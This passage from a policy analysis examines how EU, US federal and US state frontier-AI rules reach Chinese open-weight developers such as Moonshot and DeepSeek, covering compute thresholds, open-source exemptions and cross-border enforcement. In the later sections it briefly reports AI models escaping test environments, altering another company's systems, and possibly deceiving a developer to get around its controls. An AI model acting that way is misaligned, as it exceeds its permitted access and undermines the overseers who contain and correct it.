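The third route is the hardest to police, even though the companies involved are easier to find than those in the other routes. If a cloud company in Frankfurt or Virginia downloads Kimi's weights and sells European customers access to the model, a regulator can reach its offices and bank accounts. The company did not develop the model, though, and Moonshot had already placed it on the market by uploading it. The guidelines don't discuss this exact case, but their reasoning suggests that Moonshot remains the provider and that the cloud company owes none of the duties in Articles 53 and 55, unless the cloud company retrains the model so heavily that it becomes the provider of a new one.

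The same is true if an American software firm builds Kimi into a product and sells it in Europe. The firm has to follow the Act's rules for AI systems, while the duty to test the underlying model stays with Moonshot. That duty would pass to the firm that brought the model into the EU only if Moonshot had clearly excluded the EU from its distribution.

This allocation makes sense when the developer is OpenAI, which knows far more about its model than any customer does. When the developer is outside the EU's reach, the allocation puts the whole safety duty on the one company in the chain that the Commission can't easily compel. The cloud company can then sell a model whose developer skipped the safety work and compete with Mistral, which has to do that work.

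Business customers may close some of the gap. Companies that build on a model have a right to documentation from its provider and can complain to the AI Office if they don't get it. A bank that must explain its software to its regulator might avoid an undocumented model, but a startup looking for the lowest price probably won't complain.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, a firm that acts as authorised representative for model providers, and so has a close view of the process and an interest in labs taking it seriously. Mätzler writes that the AI Office had been "very cooperative" before August. It now expects providers to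 have their documents ready and a representative in place, and those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

The AI Office calls these "simple requests". Each must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company that doesn't answer gets a second request, and then risks a fine for failing to respond.

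Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

Virkkunen did not name any recipients. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others, but seems to have merged the safety requests with the copyright ones. It also says that the recipients came from different regions and that the Commission has not published the full list.

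A Chinese lab may well have received a letter, though no public account names one. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions, and at least one Chinese developer probably fitted that description. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies were contacted and quotes Virkkunen as ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. If a Chinese lab has not answered its letter, the EU's next step would be the first real test of that promise.

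The publicly known follow-up has concerned American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where in the EU they had effects. This is reasonable, since those two companies had the incidents, but it means that the only developers publicly known to be answering a second round of questions were already cooperating.

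The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk also describes an open letter in which three non-profits, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results. Such checks are difficult even with a San Francisco lab that responds to inquiries.

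### What it means not to sign the Code of Practice

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as one that does, although commentators sometimes treat not signing as opting out of the law. The company has to show by other means that it meets these duties, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, point by point. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, and it cannot cite the Code when asking for a lower fine.

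These disadvantages matter to Meta, which has thousands of employees in Europe and would rather not spend their time on extra requests, but they matter much less to a company that doesn't intend to reply. The Commission's greater loss is information. A signatory tells the AI Office what it is doing without waiting for a formal demand, whereas the AI Office knows little more about Moonshot's safety work than what Moonshot chooses to publish.

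### The data-protection cases against DeepSeek

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. European regulators have already tried to apply it to a Chinese AI lab.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask what personal data the company collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek's chatbot had just become the most downloaded app in many countries. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

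By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but Italians could still reach the chatbot through its website, and anyone could download the weights. The order made DeepSeek less convenient to use in Italy and probably lost it users, but the company did not accept the regulator's authority.

Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected to DeepSeek sending users' data to China without the protections that EU law requires. In May 2025 Kamp asked the company to meet the requirements, stop the transfers or remove its app from the German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so in June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies had to review the report promptly, but the law let them decide whether to remove the app.

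DeepSeek rewrote its privacy policy in February 2025, adding a section for European users that set out its legal grounds for using their data. Italy's competition authority separately examined whether the chatbot warned users clearly enough that it can invent facts, and closed the case in January 2026 after accepting improvements DeepSeek offered. But the company kept storing data in China, the practice the privacy regulators objected to most.

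South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek. After its privacy regulator raised similar concerns in February 2025, DeepSeek admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law, appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads. It brought the app back in late April with a revised policy. DeepSeek had no more of a corporate presence in Korea than in Italy, so a lack of local assets does not fully explain its behaviour in Europe. It may have had better advice by then, or found the Korean regulator's requests easier to meet.

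These cases suggest that a Chinese lab will make easy changes to keep a market and resist difficult ones. Adding a warning or a page of legal text takes almost no work, but keeping European data out of China would mean renting servers elsewhere and running part of the service separately. The AI Act requires both easy and difficult changes. DeepSeek might well publish a training-data summary if the Commission pressed for one, but it seems less likely to delay a release for months of safety tests at the Commission's request.

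### Leverage over a company with nothing in Europe

National courts across the EU can enforce a Commission fine, but only against property they can reach. Courts do not normally collect fines for foreign governments, and there is no reason to expect Chinese courts to make an exception.

Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined the American face-recognition company Clearview AI more than €90 million since 2022 for collecting photographs of Europeans without permission. Clearview has no office in the EU and maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. When the Dutch regulator issued its €30.5 million fine in 2024, it said it was considering whether to hold the company's directors personally responsible, because fines had not changed Clearview's behaviour.

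Unlike Clearview, Moonshot and DeepSeek are trying to sell to Europeans, so the Commission could block those sales. People in Europe may also owe these companies money, which a court could in principle seize. Moonshot is more exposed to seizure than DeepSeek because a large European cloud company that hosts Kimi K3 might owe it regular payments, while DeepSeek charges hosts nothing.

The Commission also has five years to collect a fine after it becomes final, and each attempt to collect restarts the period. A lab that ignored a fine in 2027 could still have to pay it if it opened a Paris office or bought a European startup in 2031. The deterrent effect depends on the lab's plans, and a startup unsure of surviving that long may not be deterred at all.

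European regulators have much more leverage over a company that is already in Europe. TikTok has a large office in Dublin and sells advertising across the continent. In May 2025, the Irish privacy regulator fined it €530 million for sending European users' data to China, much the same complaint that Berlin's regulator made against DeepSeek. TikTok challenged the decision in the Irish courts rather than ignoring it.

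Alibaba is in a similar position. It runs cloud data centres in Frankfurt and sells to millions of Europeans through its shopping site AliExpress, which gave the Commission binding commitments under the Digital Services Act in 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine over a Qwen model would be about $4 billion. Alibaba has enough business in Europe that ignoring such a fine would be very costly. The AI Act could therefore bind Alibaba in practice while Moonshot and DeepSeek, its competitors in China, carried on as before.

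## Exemptions for open models in EU and US rules

EU law and the US government's review of new AI models are both more lenient toward open models. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to count as systemic risks. The US review leaves out open-weight models altogether, according to press reports.

### What the EU exemption covers

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from three duties: keeping technical documentation ready for regulators, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an authorised representative if they are based outside the EU. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they trained on.

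Anyone with the weights can study how a model behaves, so EU lawmakers considered an open release already fairly transparent. But the weights don't show which books and websites went into training, or whether the developer respected publishers who had opted out. The European Commission gives this as its reason for keeping the two copyright duties.

The exemption saves a developer little money because it mostly removes paperwork, much of which a lab has already written if it explains its model properly to the public.

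To qualify for the EU exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. The licence can require credit or require modified versions to carry the same terms. It can also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, provided the ban is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular groups. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or make large users apply for a separate licence.

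The provider also can't charge for the model. The Commission counts it as charging if the provider makes businesses pay while academics use the model for free, sells support that users can't do without, or requires personal data for anything other than security. Optional paid services are allowed. DeepSeek can sell access through its API without losing the exemption because anyone can still download the weights for free. A model available only on its developer's paid service, as Kimi K3 was at first, does not qualify.

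Finally, the provider must publish the weights, the model's architecture and enough information for others to use it, including its capabilities and limitations.

### Models that are open source only in name

Developers often describe models as open source when the models don't meet these conditions. Meta did this for years with its Llama models, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta to use them. The Open Source Initiative objected repeatedly, and Meta replied that no single definition suited modern AI. The Commission's guidelines list user thresholds like Meta's among the terms that disqualify a licence.

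Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify either, because its licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such condition.

The EU AI Act requires only a summary of the training data, while the Open Source Initiative's standard definition of open source AI requires a full account, which DeepSeek does not provide. A DeepSeek model can therefore be open source under EU law without meeting that definition.

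### The 10^25 threshold

The exemption ends once a model is classified as a systemic-risk model. The provider must then supply the documentation, appoint a representative, and carry out the evaluations and risk reduction that Article 55 requires. This limit fits the reason for the exemption, since publishing a model makes it easier to study but no less useful to an attacker.

Under the EU AI Act, systemic-risk models are those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is a rough guide to capabilities, but developers can estimate it before training begins.

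EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep updated. The Commission's proposal for the amendment mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems and did not change the 10^25 threshold, so the threshold appears to still apply. The Commission can change it through secondary legislation, without amending the Act again.

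A common estimate of the compute used to train a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

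The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many leading Chinese models have a "mixture-of-experts" design instead, which sends each token through a small part of the model. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, its active parameters, on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

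6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold. The Commission's general method is to count the operations a model performs in training, so the formula should use only the active parameters. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, but most of those operations never took place.

The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. If each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice, as the Commission assumes for a similar chip, the total is about 5 × 10^24 operations. This is 50% higher than the first estimate but still well below the threshold.

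DeepSeek-V3 is now two years old. The same formula, applied to developers' published figures, gives higher results for the Chinese models released in 2026.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
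| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | at least 9.4 × 10^24 |

These estimates cover only the main training run, but the legal total also includes later fine-tuning. If a developer uses a model to generate private training data, the computing used to generate it counts too, even for data the developer discards. DeepSeek V4 Pro is so close to the threshold that later training could easily have pushed it over. The Commission allows developers' estimates to be off by up to 30%, so DeepSeek might reasonably report a figure above or below the threshold.

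Kimi K3 is probably above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It is about 2.8 times as big as Kimi K2, so if it uses the same share of its parameters on each token, it has about 90 billion active parameters. It would then pass the threshold after training on about 18.5 trillion tokens, far fewer than Z.ai or DeepSeek used for their 2026 models. If K3 uses only half that share, it would need about 37 trillion tokens to pass the threshold, and might be below it. K3.1 Pro is more likely to be above, because its extra training on the same base counts towards the same total.

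A model's compute count excludes the compute used to train any model it was distilled from. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House's Kratsios claims, K3's total includes none of the compute Anthropic used to train Claude. A distilled model can therefore be stronger than one would expect from its official compute figure.

### Models on the wrong side of the threshold

GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks and is best known for its hacking ability. It may be below the threshold if Z.ai built it on GLM-5, which was released under the MIT licence. If Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the same licence, EU rules might require only a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

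The Commission can correct this by designating a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Under the Act, it must consider factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, which must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. If a provider didn't report that its model had crossed the threshold, the duties instead date back to the day the model qualified, and the Commission can fine the provider.

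A provider whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model should not be subject to the extra duties. The provider has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. It can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers those a way of managing the risk and not proof that there is none.

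This could help developers that trail the leaders. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed model, so Moonshot could argue that Kimi does not "match or exceed" the most advanced models. The Commission might reject that argument because the gap is small. But it expects the standard to rise as the leading models improve, so in principle a model could stop counting as a systemic risk even if it could still break into a company's network just as well as before.

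### The US review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

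The order does not mention open weights, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order also does not define a covered frontier model, and warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials set the criteria too narrowly.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the details of the administration's AI framework were final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, went to the White House to go over them (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains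 hidden*). In October, it was still unknown which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Most of what is known about the framework's scope therefore comes from anonymous sources. The most detailed account is Ramkumar's (2026) Wall Street Journal report, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. It says that under the framework, the government asks to review closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity abilities, but exempts open-weight models made by American companies. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but possibly not Meta or SpaceX.

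Developers can refuse the review, so it is not strictly a frontier AI mandate, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it works like one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from the public. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limited release. It received approval for a full launch on 8 July. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but a company that had seen these events would think carefully before declining a voluntary review.

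An exempt developer avoids some uncertainty and a possible delay. The delay could matter because, if the best closed models are three months ahead of the best open-weight model, a 30-day wait uses up a third of that lead. A developer that isn't exempt would lose less time if the government tested its model while the developer was still doing its own testing.

### American and foreign open models

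The reports are clearer about American open models than about foreign ones. Ramkumar describes an exemption for models made by US companies, as does Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cite three people who said the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, without specifying where the models were made. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) infers that Chinese open models "would seem" to be left out too.

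MacCarthy is probably right about the result, but an exemption may not be the cause. If the framework covers only closed American models, it never applied to Kimi K3. The White House could bring Nvidia and Amazon into the review by dropping the exemption, but Moonshot would stay outside unless the government also extended the review to foreign companies and found a way to make them take part.

The government does test some Chinese models outside this framework, as CAISI did with Kimi K3. But Moonshot, the model's developer, did not have to wait for the results or act on them.

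The American exemption may also be temporary. According to 高, two people at the August meeting said Trump's advisers had ruled out testing open-weight models "for now". *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), published by 新华网, the website of China's state news agency, adds that an open-weight model could face review later if its abilities improve sharply.

Smaller open-model developers may find that hard to prepare for. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the August preview. A startup could therefore build a model that triggers the review without having seen the criteria, which OpenAI and Anthropic have already read.

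### Reasons to exempt open models

Supporters of the exemption argue that open models keep the AI market competitive. 高 reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models, warning that a few closed companies could otherwise dominate. Fixed safety costs burden small developers more, but Nvidia and Meta are among the richest companies in the world and can afford a month of government testing. An exemption based on company size would protect startups, including those with closed models, without exempting Nvidia.

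Open models are also useful for research and defence. Scientists can study and modify them without a developer's permission, and Hugging Face relied on GLM 5.2 after its break-in. These are good reasons to have open models, but not to release them untested. Hugging Face could still have used GLM 5.2 if Z.ai had tested it for a month first, unless the results had persuaded Z.ai not to release it.

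Much of the public argument is about banning open models, not reviewing them. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group. The campaign began in response to suggestions that officials might restrict Chinese open models as punishment for distilling American ones. A commentary in Just Security objects to a proposal to restrict open releases by American developers, arguing that coercive measures can delay competitors but don't build new industries. These objections to restrictions are compatible with wanting a developer such as Meta to test a model before publishing it.

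Outside inspection is a better argument for the EU's exemption than for the American one. Once the weights are public, any competent team can examine the model without limits set by the developer, which makes documents written for a regulator less necessary. But outside inspection is a poor replacement for testing before release, because other people already have copies by the time outsiders find a dangerous ability.

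The most convincing defence of the US exemption is that open models are not yet capable enough for it to matter. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones at cybersecurity. If the government has already tested a closed model with the same abilities, it may learn little new from testing an open one half a year later.

An open model poses more risk than a closed one with equal abilities, because only the closed model's developer can block attackers. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in the July tests and still completed a simulated attack. If the American review covers only "state-of-the-art" abilities, it has the same weakness as the EU's definition, because a model can be dangerous without being among the best. A threshold set at a fixed level of ability would work better for open models. The NSA's classified threshold might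 be set that way, but outsiders can't check.

### Reasons to include them

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a developer should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not it then publishes the weights. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had got onto the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly. At the time of the disclosure, Meta was planning to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the newer model from testing just because Meta plans to release its weights.

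The example is imperfect, since Muse Spark 1.1 might not have been advanced enough for the review even as a closed model. But it shows that the same company, using similar methods, can move from closed to open releases within months, and this doesn't make its models behave any better. MacCarthy also cites security researchers who found that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

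People often object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This reply understates the difference between open and closed models, because a closed model's developer decides who can fine-tune it.

The American review is relevant to open models because it measures hacking ability, which remains when someone removes a model's safeguards. Testing before release would help the developer decide whether to publish the weights at all, or whether to remove some dangerous knowledge first, as Moonshot did with part of K3.1 Pro's training data.

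The June intervention against Anthropic is another reason to review open models before release. The Commerce Department could take Fable and Mythos away from the public because Anthropic ran them on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have left every existing copy in use. A government therefore has to find an open model's problems before release, because it can't correct a mistake later as it can with a closed model.

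MacCarthy goes further and wants the government to ban open models that fail their tests. A ban would be much harder to carry out than testing, and people can support testing without supporting a ban. Hospitals and software companies would at least learn from the tests what kinds of attack to expect.

### Who gains from an exemption

An exemption most benefits developers that would otherwise obey the rule. In the United States, those are domestic companies such as Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Reflection AI. The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek would be outside the review with or without the exemption. The exemption lets American open-weight developers compete with them on equal terms, but it also means OpenAI and Anthropic face both Chinese and American competitors that don't go through the review.

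Exempting open models also gives American developers a reason to publish their weights. Anthropic is unlikely to give away its main product to avoid a month of testing. The choice is easier for Amazon because it also earns money from hosting models.

The EU treats open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold much the same wherever they come from. Mistral benefits slightly from the exemption because it has less documentation to write. A Chinese lab formally benefits a little more, because only non-EU providers would otherwise have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. In practice, a lab that would have ignored the documentation rules gains nothing when the EU waives them, but the Commission loses the representative it could have contacted. Above the threshold, the exemption applies to no one, and developers the Commission can't compel to comply have an advantage.

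## US frontier AI laws and developers abroad

California and New York have frontier AI laws that make no exception for open-weight models or foreign companies. In principle, a Beijing lab such as Moonshot that releases its model's weights can have the same duties as Anthropic. But both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Moonshot probably used far fewer for Kimi K3. If its next model exceeds that threshold, California could sue Moonshot for breaking the law but would have trouble collecting any money.

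### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later training. This threshold is ten times the EU's.

When releasing a new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage.

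A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments in each release report, and regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally. Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, so a small frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no fine. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

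New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts the thresholds and most of the duties in California's law. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with the state, name their main owners and contacts, and help pay for the office that oversees them. Those that operate a frontier model in New York without registering can be fined $1,000 a day.

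Illinois passed a third law in July 2026. It is the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and safety frameworks don't become compulsory until January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm considers the three laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. OpenAI and Anthropic do, but a standard that depends on a company's presence in a state is weaker against a company with no staff there.

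### Kimi K3 under the state laws

Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably has about 90 billion active parameters. To pass 10^26 operations in its main training run, Moonshot would have needed about 185 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. If Moonshot used the same 32 trillion tokens as DeepSeek, the run took about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. The extra training that produced K3.1 Pro also counts, but it would then have to be almost five times as large as the main run for the total to pass 10^26.

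Kimi would meet the other tests more easily. SB 53 doesn't limit revenue to sales in California or the United States, so worldwide revenue counts. Moonshot doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders can't be sure whether its revenue exceeds $500 million. Its affiliates' revenue would count too, but the law defines an affiliate by control. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, and a minority stake like that doesn't normally give control. Alibaba would easily meet the revenue test for its own Qwen models.

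Both states treat a free download much like paid access. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to someone else for use, modification or copying, which fits an open-weight release. The state laws are therefore stricter on open models than the voluntary federal review, which exempts American ones.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to have any particular link to California. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests this narrower scope may help the law survive legal challenges. The narrower scope probably wouldn't exclude Moonshot, which has customers around the world and publishes its weights through Hugging Face, a company based in New York.

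The laws cover derivative models less fully. Whether a company is a frontier developer seems to depend on how much computing power it used itself, so a startup that fine-tunes another lab's frontier model has no duties unless its own training passes 10^26 operations. Distillation also doesn't add the original model's training compute to the copy's total.

Moonshot may not stay below the threshold for long. On these estimates, K3 used nearly six times as much training compute as K2, released a year earlier. Another increase of that size would bring Moonshot's next model to about 10^26 operations.

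### Whether 10^26 separates leaders from followers

The threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to identify frontier developers. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year below that threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Labs usually keep their training compute secret.

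backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a further detail from Anthropic: "in many cases they used considerably less". The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, so Anthropic didn't get below the line by leaving out part of the training.

Most of the year's Claude models therefore aren't frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic publishes safety reports on these models anyway, but California doesn't require it to. Anthropic and Moonshot are in the same legal position for much of what they sell, so SB 53, whose duties are modest anyway, can explain even less of the price difference between them.

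The compute threshold may still cover the very largest models. In the LessWrong discussion, commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish said "most" models, so Claude Mythos and Fable could be above the threshold. Nesov guesses that training the first version of Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer training methods could produce an equally able model with a third as many. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5 without exceeding the threshold. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov's earlier estimates for other Claude models seem to have been too high.

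McCandlish's disclosure covers only Anthropic. OpenAI and Google may use much more compute for models of similar ability, in which case the legal threshold would capture more of their models. But a threshold that misses most of one leading developer's models is a poor test of which developers are at the frontier.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses basing limits on pretraining loss instead, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. This measure has a gap too, because it doesn't reflect what a model gains from later training. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro share a base model, so they would get the same score even though K3.1 Pro is much better at writing attack code.

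According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that the 10^26 compute threshold can miss capable models and that relying on it left the Hugging Face break-in unregulated. SB 53 might not have covered the break-in even without the threshold, because the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. California could still have required a report if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but not if the test was designed to provoke such deception.

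Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. The lower threshold would probably cover Kimi K3 and possibly DeepSeek V4 Pro, if their developers were large enough. Anthropic would benefit from rules that covered its Chinese rivals, but McCandlish argues that the change could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it trains efficiently and more of its models would become subject to the rules.

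A threshold of 10^25 wouldn't separate leaders from followers either, since it would include many of both. That is an advantage for a mandate meant to impose the same costs on every serious competitor.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them, which matters for a company in Beijing that has no reason to volunteer its training records. The department can only advise, so the Legislature would have to make any changes.

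### Suing a company in Beijing

If Moonshot trained a model above the compute threshold, earned more than $500 million a year and never published a safety framework, California's attorney general could sue it. But the court would first need personal jurisdiction, the power to make a binding decision about that defendant. The US Constitution doesn't give a state court this power over a company just because a state law covers the company.

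A company can be sued over almost anything where it is "at home", usually where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Moonshot is not at home in California, so a court there can hear a case against it only if it deliberately did business in the state and the case is connected to that business.

Paid access gives California its best argument. If Moonshot charges Californian customers for a model and the state sues over missing safety documents for that model, the connection between the sales and the lawsuit is fairly clear. Licence agreements with cloud companies in California would also help the state's case.

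A free download is a weaker basis for a lawsuit. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company had sold its machines in the United States through a distributor, and one of them injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction because the company hadn't targeted that state. Moonshot could similarly argue that it uploaded its weights for the whole world and didn't target California. A newer ruling, *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), favours California. A federal appeals court allowed a Californian to sue a Canadian payments company over data it had taken from his phone, even though the company treated Californians like everyone else.

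California would also have to deliver the legal papers. China accepts them from abroad only through its Ministry of Justice, under a treaty called the Hague Service Convention. This can take a year or more, and the ministry can refuse if it thinks a request threatens China's sovereignty or security. It might also object that the treaty covers civil and commercial cases, while California is trying to punish a company. After six months without a reply, an American judge may be able to go ahead with the case.

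Proving the case would be hard if Moonshot didn't take part. California would need evidence that training the model took more than 10^26 operations, and the best records would be in Beijing. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without government approval. Published model sizes and token counts would help an expert estimate the number of operations, but Moonshot could stop publishing them.

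If Moonshot ignored the case, California could win by default and still not be paid. Missouri sued the Chinese government and several Chinese institutions over the COVID-19 pandemic and won a judgment of about $24 billion in March 2025 after none of them defended the case. It then had to look for Chinese-owned property in the United States that it could seize. Moonshot would be an easier target in one respect because it lacks a government's legal immunity. The most useful property to seize would probably be money that American customers or cloud companies owed Moonshot.

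Enforcing SB 53 would bring a fine of at most $1 million per violation, and the law gives the attorney general no express power to order a model off the market. New York comes closer to such a power by barring large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without registering, but the daily fine is too small to deter a company with $500 million in revenue.

If one of Alibaba's Qwen models passed SB 53's compute threshold, California could enforce the law against Alibaba much more easily than against Moonshot, where enforcement would be mostly theoretical. Alibaba has American subsidiaries and its shares trade in New York, so the state could find someone to serve and assets to seize.

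### The proposed federal law

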